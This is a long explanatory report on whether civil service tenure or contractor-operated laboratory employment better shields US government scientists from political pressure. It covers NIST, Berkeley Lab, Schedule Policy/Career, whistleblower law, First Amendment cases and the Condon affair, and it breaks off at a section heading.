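# Civil Service Protections and Contractor Employment as Defenses Against Politicizing Government Technical Staff

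## Two ways to employ a government scientist

The United States government relies on two kinds of scientific staff. Some are civil servants, career employees who work directly for federal agencies and normally keep their jobs when a new president takes office. Others work at contractor-operated laboratories, which the government owns or funds. The government pays a university, nonprofit or company to run the laboratory, and that contractor employs the staff. Congress appropriates most of the money that supports both groups, and both answer indirectly to officials who can lose their positions as a result of an election.

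If a new administration dislikes a technical body's findings, which scientist is safer, the civil servant or the contractor's employee? The question matters in practice because the federal center that tests artificial intelligence systems sits inside a civil service agency, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a contractor-operated laboratory beside it.

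The danger is politicization, which means using control over staff, programs or findings to serve the political aims of those in office at the expense of professional judgment. A new administration may properly decide to spend more on one field of research and less on another. That decision is not politicization by itself, even if some scientists lose out, because it need not come at the expense of professional judgment.

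### A civil service agency: NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows 3,309 permanent positions for fiscal year 2026, excluding its semiconductor subsidy program. The under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, a political appointee who requires Senate confirmation, heads the institute. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, lists a 46-43 Senate vote on the post on May 18, 2026. Associate directors rank below the under secretary, and the laboratories are below them, so the chain of command from a bench scientist to the cabinet is short and consists entirely of federal employees.

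NIST appoints a scientist to a federal position rather than signing an ordinary employment contract with her. Her managers set her work within programs that Congress funds. Her salary comes mainly from those appropriations, with a smaller share from other agencies and customers who pay NIST for services.

The agency can also dismiss her, but only by a set procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), federal law generally permits removal only for cause or for unacceptable performance. Employees who have served long enough are entitled to advance notice and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears such cases independently of the employing agency. These rules, together with the requirement to hire on merit, are the civil service protections. The most disputed exception is Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career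 jobs deemed to influence policy. Employees in these jobs lose most of the protections.

Postdoctoral fellows, guest scientists and contractors also work in NIST buildings, but without this status. NIST calls them associates and counts them outside its permanent federal workforce.

### A contractor-operated laboratory: Berkeley Lab

Contractors operate 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the Army wanted leading scientists quickly and hired outside organizations to recruit and manage them. Congress kept the model after the war. The government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs the laboratory day to day.

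Most of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run under long-term agreements with a sponsoring federal agency. Part 35 of the federal purchasing rules, in the rewritten version titled *FAR Overhaul*, requires an FFRDC to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. This legal duty lasts only as long as the agreement, which the same rules limit to five years at a time. Before any renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, and the head of the agency decides whether to continue.

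Scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, for example, are employees of the University of California, which staffs and manages the laboratory under *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* with the Department of Energy. The university must carry out the missions and programs that the department assigns. The two sides plan the research together, but under *970.5211-1 Work authorization*, a standard clause in the department's laboratory contracts, the department's contracting officer, who administers the agreement, "may unilaterally assign work." The department can also take work out of the contract.

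The university pays laboratory staff under its own salary system, and the department reimburses it. Federal officials approve individual salaries only for the laboratory director and a few key managers, though they can see what everyone else is paid. Advocates of contracting expect it to attract better technical staff partly because of this freedom to set pay. However, the contract allows for a pay freeze ordered by the Secretary of Energy.

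The university's financial stake is small. Its maximum performance fee for fiscal year 2026 is about $10.9 million, less than one percent of the estimated cost base of $1.23 billion. The larger risk is that it could lose the contract to run the laboratory. The contract's fee schedule runs to May 2030, and other operators face similar dates. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists an October 2028 end date for the agreement with Triad National Security, the consortium that runs Los Alamos.

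The contractor is responsible for disciplining and dismissing its own employees, but the Department of Energy can intervene. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause I.120* (2019) shows the standard form of this power. If the contractor fails to remove someone whom the department considers incompetent, careless or insubordinate, or whose continued work it considers "inimical to the Department's mission," the contracting officer may order the removal with the Secretary of Energy's approval. The order takes the person off the contract work but does not end their employment. A university with campuses elsewhere might find the scientist another post, which would be harder for a company that exists only to run one laboratory.

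A contractor's employee may have little protection from the contractor. Many American workers are employed at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without stating a cause, except for reasons the law forbids. John McCarthy, a "Distinguished Scientist" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lost his job and sued the operating company, UT-Battelle, arguing that the laboratory handbook gave him a contractual right to peer review. Judge Inman (2004), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, affirmed the ruling against him because McCarthy was an at-will employee and the handbook was not an employment contract. Judging by the opinion's opening account, this was an ordinary employment dispute, but the same rule would apply to a politically motivated dismissal unless a specific law forbade the motive.

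At-will status varies among contractor staff. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *UC-Managed DOE National Laboratories Policy on At Will Upper Management Personnel*, archived in 2008, applied it to upper managers, who served at the director's discretion. The special rule for managers suggests that at-will status was not the default for everyone under them. Terms of contractor employment therefore vary, and a scientist's job security depends a good deal on which contractor she works for.

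### The exception within the Energy Department

The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) is the only one of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories that the government both owns and operates. Its federal scientists apply through USAJOBS, the government's hiring site, and receive federal benefits. Its workforce of about 1,500 consists of both federal employees and site-support contractors (NETL, 2026).

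NETL's leadership has presented federal status as a source of independence. Writing as the laboratory's director, Anderson said in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* that the model lets the laboratory act as an "honest broker" and give unbiased analysis of technologies and policies. The purchasing rules call for nearly the same quality in FFRDCs, which are supposed to have it because they stand outside the government. Since independence is attributed to both arrangements, the employer's identity alone can't explain why a scientist in either position could safely give an unwelcome answer.

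### What political pressure can aim at

An official who wants to get rid of an unwelcome result can target the person, the program or the finding, and a defense against one approach may be useless against another.

Personal pressure on a scientist means dismissal, the threat of it, or a lesser penalty such as a transfer or a blocked promotion. The scientist's legal status matters most here because it determines who can impose the penalty and what they must prove.

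Pressure on the program, unlike pressure on the person, means cutting the money or ending the project. NIST's budget request for fiscal year 2027 shows how a program can lose money while its scientists keep their jobs. The administration asked for $853.9 million, against $1.847 billion enacted for 2026. About two thirds of the difference is one-time projects that Congress had directed, so the total overstates the cut to NIST's own work. Within that work, the request would cut the budget for fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, by $52.9 million, or a fifth, but keep all 886 positions. Artificial intelligence would gain $16.1 million and 34 positions. These changes are consistent with a shift in priorities and do not prove politicization, but an official who wanted to punish a research group could use the same budget lines and give the same reasons.

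Pressure on the finding means suppressing, delaying or altering a result while leaving the scientist and the budget alone. It can work through routine administrative rules. Under government-wide guidance that NIST's budget request adopts, federal money may not pay for publishing research results unless a statute requires the publication or an agency has approved it in advance. The stated purpose is to stop charging taxpayers several times for the same research, and the rule restricts payment, not permission to publish. But when a paper's fees need prior approval, someone has an opportunity to delay the paper.

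Contractor scientists also face rules on communicating with the press. A standard public affairs clause, found in an older Department of Energy contract, requires the contractor to coordinate with department officials when it releases information about the department's policies and programs to the press. The Berkeley contract contains the same clause but limits its effect. In a section on intellectual and scientific freedom, the University of California and the department agree that laboratory scientists have the right to publish and to take part in open debate, within the limits of the contract and the law on protected information. They also agree that the public affairs clause is not meant to stop anyone from accurately reporting research results. A civil servant can have comparable rights under an agency policy, but the university is a party to its agreement and can object if the department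 disregards it.

### Tenure and distance

Two theories explain how a government scientist might withstand political pressure. The tenure theory holds that scientists can speak plainly because they know they are hard to dismiss. If an official must give notice, state reasons and defend them before an outside board, dismissing a scientist for an unwelcome finding takes time, creates a public record and may fail. Most officials will not think it worth the trouble.

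The distance theory relies on putting another employer between the politician and the scientist. An official cannot dismiss someone who works for a university; he has to persuade the university to do it or invoke a formal power that requires a cabinet secretary's approval. The Federation of American Scientists uses this idea in a proposal, arguing that the independent status of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) lets them provide objective analysis. It also cites an expert panel's view that the best sponsors decide what research is needed and let the laboratory decide how to do it. This distance can shrink, however, and the Federation acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its laboratories led to micromanagement.

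The theories make different predictions for each target.

| Target of pressure | What the tenure theory predicts for civil servants | What the distance theory predicts for contractor staff |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Officials rarely dismiss protected scientists over findings, and often lose on appeal when they try. Staff without full protection, such as new hires on probation, go first. | Officials rarely reach individual scientists. Hiring freezes and layoffs ordered for federal employees pass contractor staff by. |
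| The program | Little protection. Scientists may keep their posts for a while after the money has gone. | Little protection. Jobs disappear soon after the money, because the contractor has no other funds to pay for them. |
| The finding | Scientists refuse to alter results and object openly, but their superiors still control what the agency publishes. | Scientists publish through the contractor, and suppression requires the contractor's cooperation. |

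Both theories are weakest in the program row. A contractor might in principle fund a threatened project with its own money, but the Berkeley contract normally caps university-funded research at two percent of what the laboratory receives from the department, and the contracting officer must approve it. Neither theory offers much protection to the person in charge, either. NIST's head is a political appointee. The department must approve the salary of a contractor's laboratory director, and the removal clause expressly covers the contractor's most senior key person.

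The two theories depend on different conditions. Tenure works only if the protections stay in force and an appeals body enforces them. A president who can move a job into an unprotected category, or an appeals board that cannot act, would leave the civil servant without effective protection. For distance to work, the contractor must be willing to refuse its sponsor, which also decides whether the contractor keeps the laboratory. A contractor anxious about renewal might discipline a scientist, or quietly discourage a paper, before anyone in Washington asks. That would be the worst case for the distance theory and the hardest to detect, because there would be no record of anyone using the formal removal power.

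### The evidence available

Several kinds of evidence bear on these predictions, and each has limits. Legal texts establish what officials may do, but not how often they do it. Historical cases show officials using these powers, though mostly in disputes that became famous. Staffing records count departures without giving motives. Statistical studies can compare many agencies at once, but few of them concern scientists in particular. Surveys can detect fear and self-censorship that leave no other trace, although they rely on what people choose to report. Pay data bear on whether either employer can hire the staff in the first place, and the short history of the federal AI testing center provides a recent case.

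No controlled experiment compares the two arrangements. NIST and Berkeley differ in their parent department, subject matter and political visibility, so a difference in how they fare may have nothing to do with who employs their scientists. Comparing Berkeley with NETL, a federally staffed laboratory in the same department as 16 contractor-operated ones, removes the difference in department but not the difference in subject matter. NETL works on energy technology, including coal, oil and gas, where administrations disagree sharply about what the government should support. Anderson described its mission as helping to decarbonize the economy; by June 2026 NETL was listing centers of excellence in coal and in oil and gas. If its scientists did better or worse than Berkeley's under a given president, the subject of their research would explain the difference at least as well as their civil service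 status.

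## What the law allows: reclassifying and dismissing each kind of employee

### Dismissal under the ordinary rules

Federal law gives an agency two ways to dismiss a career scientist, and both take time. Chapter 75 of Title 5, the part of the United States Code on federal employment, covers misconduct and most other grounds. The agency must show that removing her will "promote the efficiency of the service." It must give her at least 30 days' written notice and state its reasons, though the notice can be shorter if it has good cause to suspect her of a serious crime. She has at least seven days to reply and may use a lawyer, and a manager then issues a written decision. The same steps apply to demotions and to suspensions of more than two weeks.

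Chapter 43 deals only with poor performance. The agency must tell the scientist which critical part of her job she is failing and give her a chance to improve before it proposes removal, which again requires 30 days' notice. In return, the agency needs less evidence to defend the removal if she appeals.

She has 30 days to appeal either kind of dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An administrative judge hears the witnesses, and the agency has to prove its case. Whoever loses can ask the board's members to review the decision, and the employee can then go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. If she wins, she can get reinstatement and back pay. But the appeal comes after the dismissal, so she usually has no salary while she waits.

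Section 2302 of Title 5 adds a list of forbidden motives, including party affiliation, refusal to engage in political activity, and retaliation for reporting lawbreaking or gross waste. The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints and can bring them before the board. A whistleblower can go to the board herself if the Special Counsel does not act within 120 days. Since 2012 the law has also covered employees who report censorship of research, if they reasonably believe the censorship involves a problem such as illegality, gross mismanagement or a danger to public health. A scientist who reports that a superior suppressed a safety result may therefore have a whistleblower claim, but one who only publishes an unwelcome number will probably have to rely on chapters 75 and 43.

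New employees cannot rely on those chapters. Probation usually lasts one year in the competitive service, which fills jobs through open competition. Many employees in the excepted service, which hires by other routes, wait two years for appeal rights. Until then an agency can dismiss a scientist with a short written notice. She can still complain to the Special Counsel about a forbidden motive, but she has no general right to make the agency prove its reasons. In April 2025 President Trump also reversed the default at the end of probation, so an employee now leaves automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping her is in the public interest. Agencies dismissed probationary staff in large numbers that year. A new technical unit is especially exposed because most of its staff may be on probation at once.

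The board has not protected employees reliably. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members to decide cases, and it built up a backlog of about 3,800. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Cathy Harris, without citing any of the grounds the statute allows. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while Harris sued, and the board again lacked a quorum for about half of that year, until the Senate confirmed a new member in October. Administrative judges kept hearing cases during both periods, but a losing party could ask for review by a board that was unable to act. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the president could remove board members at will, so even when the board has a quorum, its members may now fear being dismissed for political reasons themselves when they rule on such dismissals.

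### From Schedule F to the order of June 2026

Chapter 75 does not apply to an excepted-service job once the president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, has determined that the job has a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character." For decades the government associated that phrase with political appointees, who expect to leave with the president who chose them. On October 21, 2020, President Trump created Schedule F, which applied the phrase to career staff.

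Few agencies had time to respond. The Office of Management and Budget (2020), which prepares the president's budget, asked in November to move jobs involving "substantive participation" in developing or advocating policy. President Biden revoked the order on January 22, 2021, according to a Congressional Research Service text that FEDweek reprinted. In April 2024, Biden's OPM tried to prevent a revival with a regulation that limited the disputed phrase to political appointments and gave any employee moved involuntarily a right to appeal to the board.

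President Trump reinstated the schedule on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. OPM still went through formal rulemaking to repeal the 2024 regulation, and it received about 40,500 comments, 94 percent of them opposed. OPM published the final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on February 6, and it took effect in March. The 2024 regulation therefore seems to have protected career staff for about another year.

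The 2026 rule left it to the president personally to choose which jobs to reclassify. The Congressional Research Service explains that this matters in court because the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside an agency's arbitrary decisions, but the president is not an agency under that law.

On June 3, 2026, the president signed the order that moved the first jobs. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts over 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix. About 8,000 people held them, since several employees can share one position description. According to OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 97 percent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the government's main pay scale. The administration originally expected to move about 50,000 people.

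### What a reclassified employee loses

The employee keeps her job, pay grade and pension but becomes at-will. Kupor (2026), in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, told agencies that they could suspend, demote or dismiss such staff without following chapter 75 or chapter 43, and that the staff could not appeal those actions to the board. OPM (2026) stated that these employees are "at-will at all times," regardless of years of service, correcting an earlier guide that had suggested otherwise.

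An agency can now dismiss a Schedule Policy/Career employee with a single letter. OPM advises agencies to consult it first and to give reasonable advance notice unless the employee has committed serious misconduct, but it sets no minimum number of days. The agency can put her on leave in the meantime. It can dismiss her for refusing a transfer to another city. An ordinary civil servant can also lose her job for refusing such a transfer, but she can ask the board to decide whether the transfer was genuine. Under the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), a Schedule Policy/Career employee also loses severance pay if the agency's written notice gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason. She cannot appeal to the board over whether that reason is true.

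Some protections remain. Kupor wrote that agencies may not demand a pledge of personal or political loyalty and must fill vacancies on merit. They must also follow the normal rules for a reduction in force. Employees do not automatically lose their union membership, but agencies must ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority whether those who make policy still belong in a bargaining unit.

For scientists, the most serious loss may be outside review of whistleblower complaints. Section 2302 excludes policy-influencing jobs, so scientists reclassified into those jobs lose review by the Special Counsel and the board. The president's order tells agencies to adopt internal policies against the same motives that section 2302 forbids. Gilbert Employment Law's *How to Determine If You Are Now In Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes the replacement as a grievance process inside the agency where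 the retaliation took place. An honest agency might handle such a complaint well, but if the agency's head wanted the whistleblower gone, the head's own subordinates would make the final decision.

### Which scientific jobs are on the list

The White House appendix lists only four position numbers at NIST, all for policy advisers or their supervisors and none for laboratory scientists. It does not identify the offices these positions belong to, so it does not show whether any were at the AI testing center.

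The Energy Department's entries are longer but mostly cover lawyers, budget staff, procurement analysts and grant program managers. The Office of Science, which sponsors Berkeley Lab, has two entries, a supervisory financial specialist and a program manager. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the department's only laboratory with federal scientists, has no heading. NASA's entries cover legislative affairs, program specialists and management analysts.

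The order lists 16 position numbers for "Health Scientist" and 22 for "Supervisory Health Scientist" at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, along with epidemiologists and a research biologist. At the National Institutes of Health, it covers the deputy director for intramural research, who helps run the institutes' own laboratories, and branch chiefs and division directors who influence at least $20 million in research grants and set funding priorities. The entry for these managers has no position numbers, so someone has to judge who fits the description. The Navy's list includes four position numbers for "Computer Scientist" and four for "Scientist."

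Not everyone with a listed job title is covered. According to OPM, an employee is covered only if her title, office and position number all match the appendix, and an agency should move people with different duties off a shared position description. Bednar gives the example of the Justice Department, which has more than 10,000 attorneys, more than the order moved across the whole government. The "Attorney Advisor" entry therefore cannot cover every attorney adviser. A title also doesn't show what an employee does. The "Program Manager" at the Office of Science could be a physicist who chooses research projects or an administrator who tracks spending. Some of the CDC's health scientists may well shape policy, but the appendix gives no reasons for any individual entry.

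Being left off the list is also weak reassurance, because OPM accepts further nominations from agencies and the president can add jobs by another order. The Department of Energy warned applicants in one job notice that the post might move into the schedule, where they could lose their protection, and that the decision would be "not appealable."

The criteria can be applied broadly. The Department of Defense's *Identification of Positions for Placement in Schedule Policy and Career* (2025) counted as qualifying duties both publicly advocating agency policy, including on social media, and presenting a program's resource needs to White House budget examiners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's interpretation also covers staff "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" proposed regulations or guidance. A laboratory chief who defends her budget could therefore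 qualify, as could a measurement scientist who comments on a draft technical guideline, even if neither decides any policy.

### The case for the change and the replies

OPM's first argument is accountability. Voters elect a president, who has to work through career officials, and some of those officials do their jobs badly or resist instructions. The White House order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. If dismissal is that difficult, the protections also shelter employees who deserve to be dismissed.

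Another argument is historical. The Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced patronage with competitive examinations but left most employees removable at will. According to OPM, the reformers saw little danger in this because an official who fired a political opponent could not give the job to a supporter. Veterans gained the right to appeal outside their agencies only in 1944, and other employees gained it later. When Congress created the present system in 1978, it deliberately left out policy-influencing jobs.

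The history is good evidence that lifelong tenure was not part of the original merit system, but it gives less reassurance that merit hiring alone protects scientific findings. Merit hiring removes the incentive for patronage dismissals because the official cannot choose a successor for loyalty. An official who wants to silence a researcher, however, benefits from her departure no matter who replaces her, and her colleagues may keep quiet as a result. The survey figures reflect what supervisors believe about federal employees in general, and do not show that poor performance is concentrated in the jobs on the list.

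Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects that the list doesn't match its justification, because many of the jobs concern procurement, personnel and budgets rather than policy. Bednar argues that controlling the managers who run an agency day to day is a way to control the career staff beneath them. On this view, a NIST scientist could be affected without being reclassified if the people who approve her hiring, travel or equipment can be fired overnight.

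*Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports a warning from Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, that workers who once reported waste and mismanagement would now be "afraid for their jobs if they speak out." The union also criticized the order's separate bonus pool for reclassified staff. OPM replies that its rule forbids patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination. The rule does forbid them, but the dispute is over enforcement, which for these employees would be left largely to their own agency.

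### The lawsuits

Unions and advocacy groups challenged the schedule before it covered anyone, and courts paused much of the litigation until the president named specific jobs. In one of the main cases, the National Treasury Employees Union had 14 days from the June 3 order to file a new complaint. The suits were still under way in June.

One union challenge concerns the president's power to make exceptions from the competitive service. The statute allows them when they are "necessary" for good administration, and the unions want judges to review that necessity. They have some precedent in *NTEU v. Horner*, where the D.C. Circuit threw out an earlier reclassification because OPM had not supported its claim that new examinations would cost too much. OPM answers that it has explained itself at length this time. The same court held in *Roth v. Brownell* (1954) that the government had to follow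 its removal procedures when it moved an employee's job out of the competitive service. OPM replies that in 1978 Congress repealed the language behind that ruling.

The meaning of "policy-making" is also in dispute. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which may help the unions. The Congressional Research Service is unsure, though, how the change applies to a reading adopted by the president. Bednar suspects that the administration chose mostly senior supervisors for the first list because their reclassification is the easiest to defend in court. A ruling in the administration's favor could then support reclassifying jobs less closely connected to policy.

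The constitutional argument is that employees who could be dismissed only for cause held a form of property, which the government took without notice or a hearing. Bednar considers the claim serious but expects the Supreme Court to be hostile to it. Whatever the courts decide, a future president could revoke the order, as President Biden did in 2021, and the next could restore it. Only a statute would give a scientist planning a thirty-year career much certainty, and Congress had not passed one when the order took effect.

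### Contractor staff

These civil service rules do not directly apply to a scientist at a contractor-operated laboratory. She does not hold a federal position, so the president cannot reclassify her job, and chapters 75 and 43 give her no rights. Her job security comes from her employer's policies, any union contract, state law and a few federal rules for contractors.

The private companies and nonprofits that run most of the laboratories generally employ people at will, as the McCarthy case at Oak Ridge illustrated. Many states let an at-will employee sue if her dismissal violates an important public policy, for example if she was fired for refusing to break the law. Being fired for publishing an unpopular result does not obviously qualify.

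A union contract can give her considerably more protection, because it usually requires just cause for dismissal and sends disputes to an outside arbitrator. The president cannot cancel her contract by order. Federal employees are more exposed, since in March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many agencies, including most of the Energy Department, on national security grounds. But unions at the laboratories are less common among senior researchers than among craft and technical workers.

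Berkeley Lab is unusual because its contractor, the University of California, is a public body. If the university's policies promise to dismiss a career employee only for cause, the Constitution requires the university to give her notice and a chance to respond first, as the Supreme Court held for public employees in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). Her protection therefore resembles a civil servant's, but it comes from a state institution and no president can amend it.

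Two federal laws protect contractor whistleblowers. Under section 4712 of Title 41, a contractor may not punish an employee for reporting gross mismanagement or waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority or violation of law connected with a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee must report to an appropriate recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, a federal contract official or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who is punished has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The head of the agency can then order reinstatement and back pay. If the agency denies relief or does not act within 210 days, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court and request a jury trial.

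The same section bars a contractor from defending a reprisal on the grounds that an executive branch official requested it, unless the request was a binding order within the official's authority. An Energy Department order removing someone from contract work might fit this exception, but an informal phone call from a political appointee would not.

The Energy Department's own program, in Part 708 of its regulations, covers similar disclosures and protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful or dangerous work. The deadline for filing a complaint is much shorter, at 90 days. An administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals can hold a hearing. If the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the contractor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

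Reclassified federal employees who report a danger therefore have weaker protection than contractors' employees, because they must rely mainly on a process inside their own agency, while contractors' employees can take their cases to a jury. Ordinary civil servants can still go to the Special Counsel and the board. But neither contractor scheme protects scientific disagreement as such. A finding that a reactor part is likely to crack would probably count as reporting a danger, but a finding that a favored program does not work might not.

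### The First Amendment for employees and contractors

The Constitution limits political dismissals even where no statute does. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, had replaced Republican staff who lacked civil service protection. The Supreme Court ruled that the government may not dismiss ordinary employees for their party allegiance, but made an exception for policymaking jobs. *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), which involved two assistant public defenders, narrowed the exception to cases where the employer can show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the rule to hiring, promotion, transfer and recall after a layoff. In that case, the governor had frozen state hiring except where his office gave permission, and the plaintiffs said the office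 favored Republicans.

These cases could still help someone in Schedule Policy/Career. The president can remove a job's chapter 75 protections by reclassifying it, but under *Branti* a court would ask whether the job really requires a member of the president's party. The government would struggle to show that for a health scientist, especially since it insists that these jobs remain nonpartisan.

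A scientist may be punished for a result she published rather than for her party, which raises a different legal problem. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and publishing results is usually one of a government researcher's duties. The Court left open whether the rule applies to academic scholarship, and the federal appeals court for California has since exempted professors' teaching and academic writing. A Berkeley Lab scientist might argue for the same exemption, though she may not be a professor. The First Amendment does not normally bind a company that runs a laboratory.

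The Court extended protection to contractors in two decisions on the same day in 1996. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas trash hauler lost a county contract after criticizing the commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city stopped calling a towing company whose owner had refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign. The Court held that government may not end these business relationships in retaliation for protected speech or political association, though courts must weigh the government's legitimate interests as a customer.

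Both decisions protect the contractor, which in a laboratory dispute is the operator, not the scientist. They would matter if the Energy Department threatened a company's contract because the company had publicly defended an employee. But *Umbehr* did not address bidders for new contracts, and a laboratory operator becomes a bidder whenever the department opens its contract to competition. It is also doubtful whether a state university has First Amendment rights of its own to assert against the federal government.

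The scientist's best constitutional argument may come from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech the officials dislike. But the official in *Vullo* was a state regulator pressuring insurers she supervised, and courts could treat an agency that pays for the research differently. Damages would be hard to win in any case, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Court refused to allow damages suits against individual federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

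### One unwelcome result, two employers

Suppose a scientist tests a product that the administration has promoted and finds that it fails often. She follows every internal rule and publishes the result, and a political appointee wants her removed. The table shows her legal position under each employment arrangement. It omits discrimination law, which protects her in all of them.

| Her employer and status | Who can dismiss her | Minimum time | Outside review |
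|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, past probation | NIST managers | Normally 30 days from notice, and longer for a charge of poor performance | The board, then the Federal Circuit |
| NIST, on probation | NIST managers | No fixed minimum | The Special Counsel, if she alleges a forbidden motive |
| NIST, reclassified | NIST managers, who should consult OPM first | No fixed minimum | No appeal to the board; possibly a constitutional claim in court |
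| Berkeley Lab, career employee | The University of California | Set by university policy or a union contract | Arbitration if a union contract provides it; court for due process or whistleblower claims |
| Company-run laboratory, at will | The company | None | An inspector general and then a court, for whistleblower claims only |

At NIST the appointee is in the scientist's chain of command. If she has finished probation, he needs a charge that will be upheld at a hearing, and publishing an accurate paper is not one. He might look for something else, such as a late report or a misuse of travel funds, and the board would have to decide whether the charge was true and serious enough to justify removal. She could wait many months without pay for a decision, or years if the board lost its quorum again. If she were on probation or in Schedule Policy/Career, she could lose her job within days,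 and he would not have to prove anything to an outside body first.

At Berkeley Lab the appointee has no authority to dismiss her. He can ask the university to do so, but it would have to follow its own procedures and could cite the publication right in its contract. He can also seek a formal removal order, but that needs the Secretary of Energy's approval, and even then the scientist might keep a university job. If he persuaded a company to act, it could dismiss an at-will scientist the same day and might record only a business decision.

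On paper, a NIST scientist past probation has the strongest right to challenge a dismissal, while the Berkeley scientist is harder for the appointee to reach. The least protected are the probationary or reclassified federal employee, whom he can dismiss directly and quickly, and the company's at-will scientist if her employer is unwilling to resist.

A contractor scientist's protection also depends on the department officials who administer the laboratory's contract, because they can refuse an improper request to use their powers against her. These officials are civil servants, so the president can reclassify them. The June 2026 appendix already includes the Office of Science program manager, procurement analysts at the department's headquarters, and lawyers in its field offices, though the titles do not show whether any of them oversees a particular laboratory. If the official who receives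 an appointee's request can be dismissed by a single letter, the scientist loses some of her protection even though her own terms of employment have not changed.

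## Historical cases of political pressure on government and laboratory scientists, 1947 to 2011

Officials sometimes try to remove a scientist without using the dismissal rules, by asking for a resignation, changing a contract, or withdrawing a security clearance (government permission to see classified information). Five disputes illustrate these methods. The earliest began with a congressman's campaign, first reported in newspapers in 1947, against the head of a federal laboratory.

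### Edward Condon and the House committee

Edward Condon, a theoretical physicist, became director of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in the fall of 1945. He also helped draft the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control, and he argued for open scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, traces his troubles to J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey congressman who had fought that law and later chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities.

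On March 1, 1948, the committee issued a report that called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." The report did not accuse him of breaking any law, and relied on his acquaintances and his membership in a society for sharing unclassified science with the Soviets. The committee quoted a letter in which FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reported that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but it left out Hoover's next sentence, that no evidence connected those contacts with spying. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to fire Condon or explain why it was keeping him.

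The committee could embarrass Condon but not dismiss him, and the people who could dismiss him took his side. A program that President Truman set up in 1947 required every government employee to pass a loyalty check or lose the job. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared Condon six days before the report, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, later gave him a security clearance. Truman ordered departments not to give loyalty files to Congress, and he refused to release Condon's even after the House voted to demand it. By the end of 1948 Condon seemed to have won. Thomas went to prison not long afterward for padding his payroll.

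Neither clearance was final. In April 1951 another member of the committee revived the charges, and the Commerce Department began to review Condon's loyalty again under revised rules. He left that August for a well-paid post at Corning Glass Works. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, he also felt he could no longer represent the Bureau effectively before Congress. Because he resigned, he had no dismissal to appeal.

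Condon still faced political pressure as a private employee at Corning. In 1954 he needed a clearance to work on a classified project the company was doing for the Navy. He received it in June, but the secretary of the navy revoked it in October after the *Washington Post* reported that he had been cleared. Vice President Nixon, who was campaigning in Montana, took credit for the revocation. Condon pointed out that four boards had already cleared him, but by December he was tired of the fight and gave up. He then left Corning to look for a university post.

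Universities also hesitated to hire Condon. New York University offered him the chair of its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal money. The next navy secretary, Thomas Gates, was also a trustee of the University of Pennsylvania and blocked a permanent job there. In 1956 Condon found a secure position at Washington University, whose chancellor had a record of hiring people in Condon's situation.

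Of these cases, Condon's comes closest to a direct comparison of federal and contractor employment, because he faced the same suspicion in both. He did better in the federal job, but only while the president was willing to defend him. At Corning, one official could bar him from Navy work without needing the company's agreement.

### The AD-X2 affair

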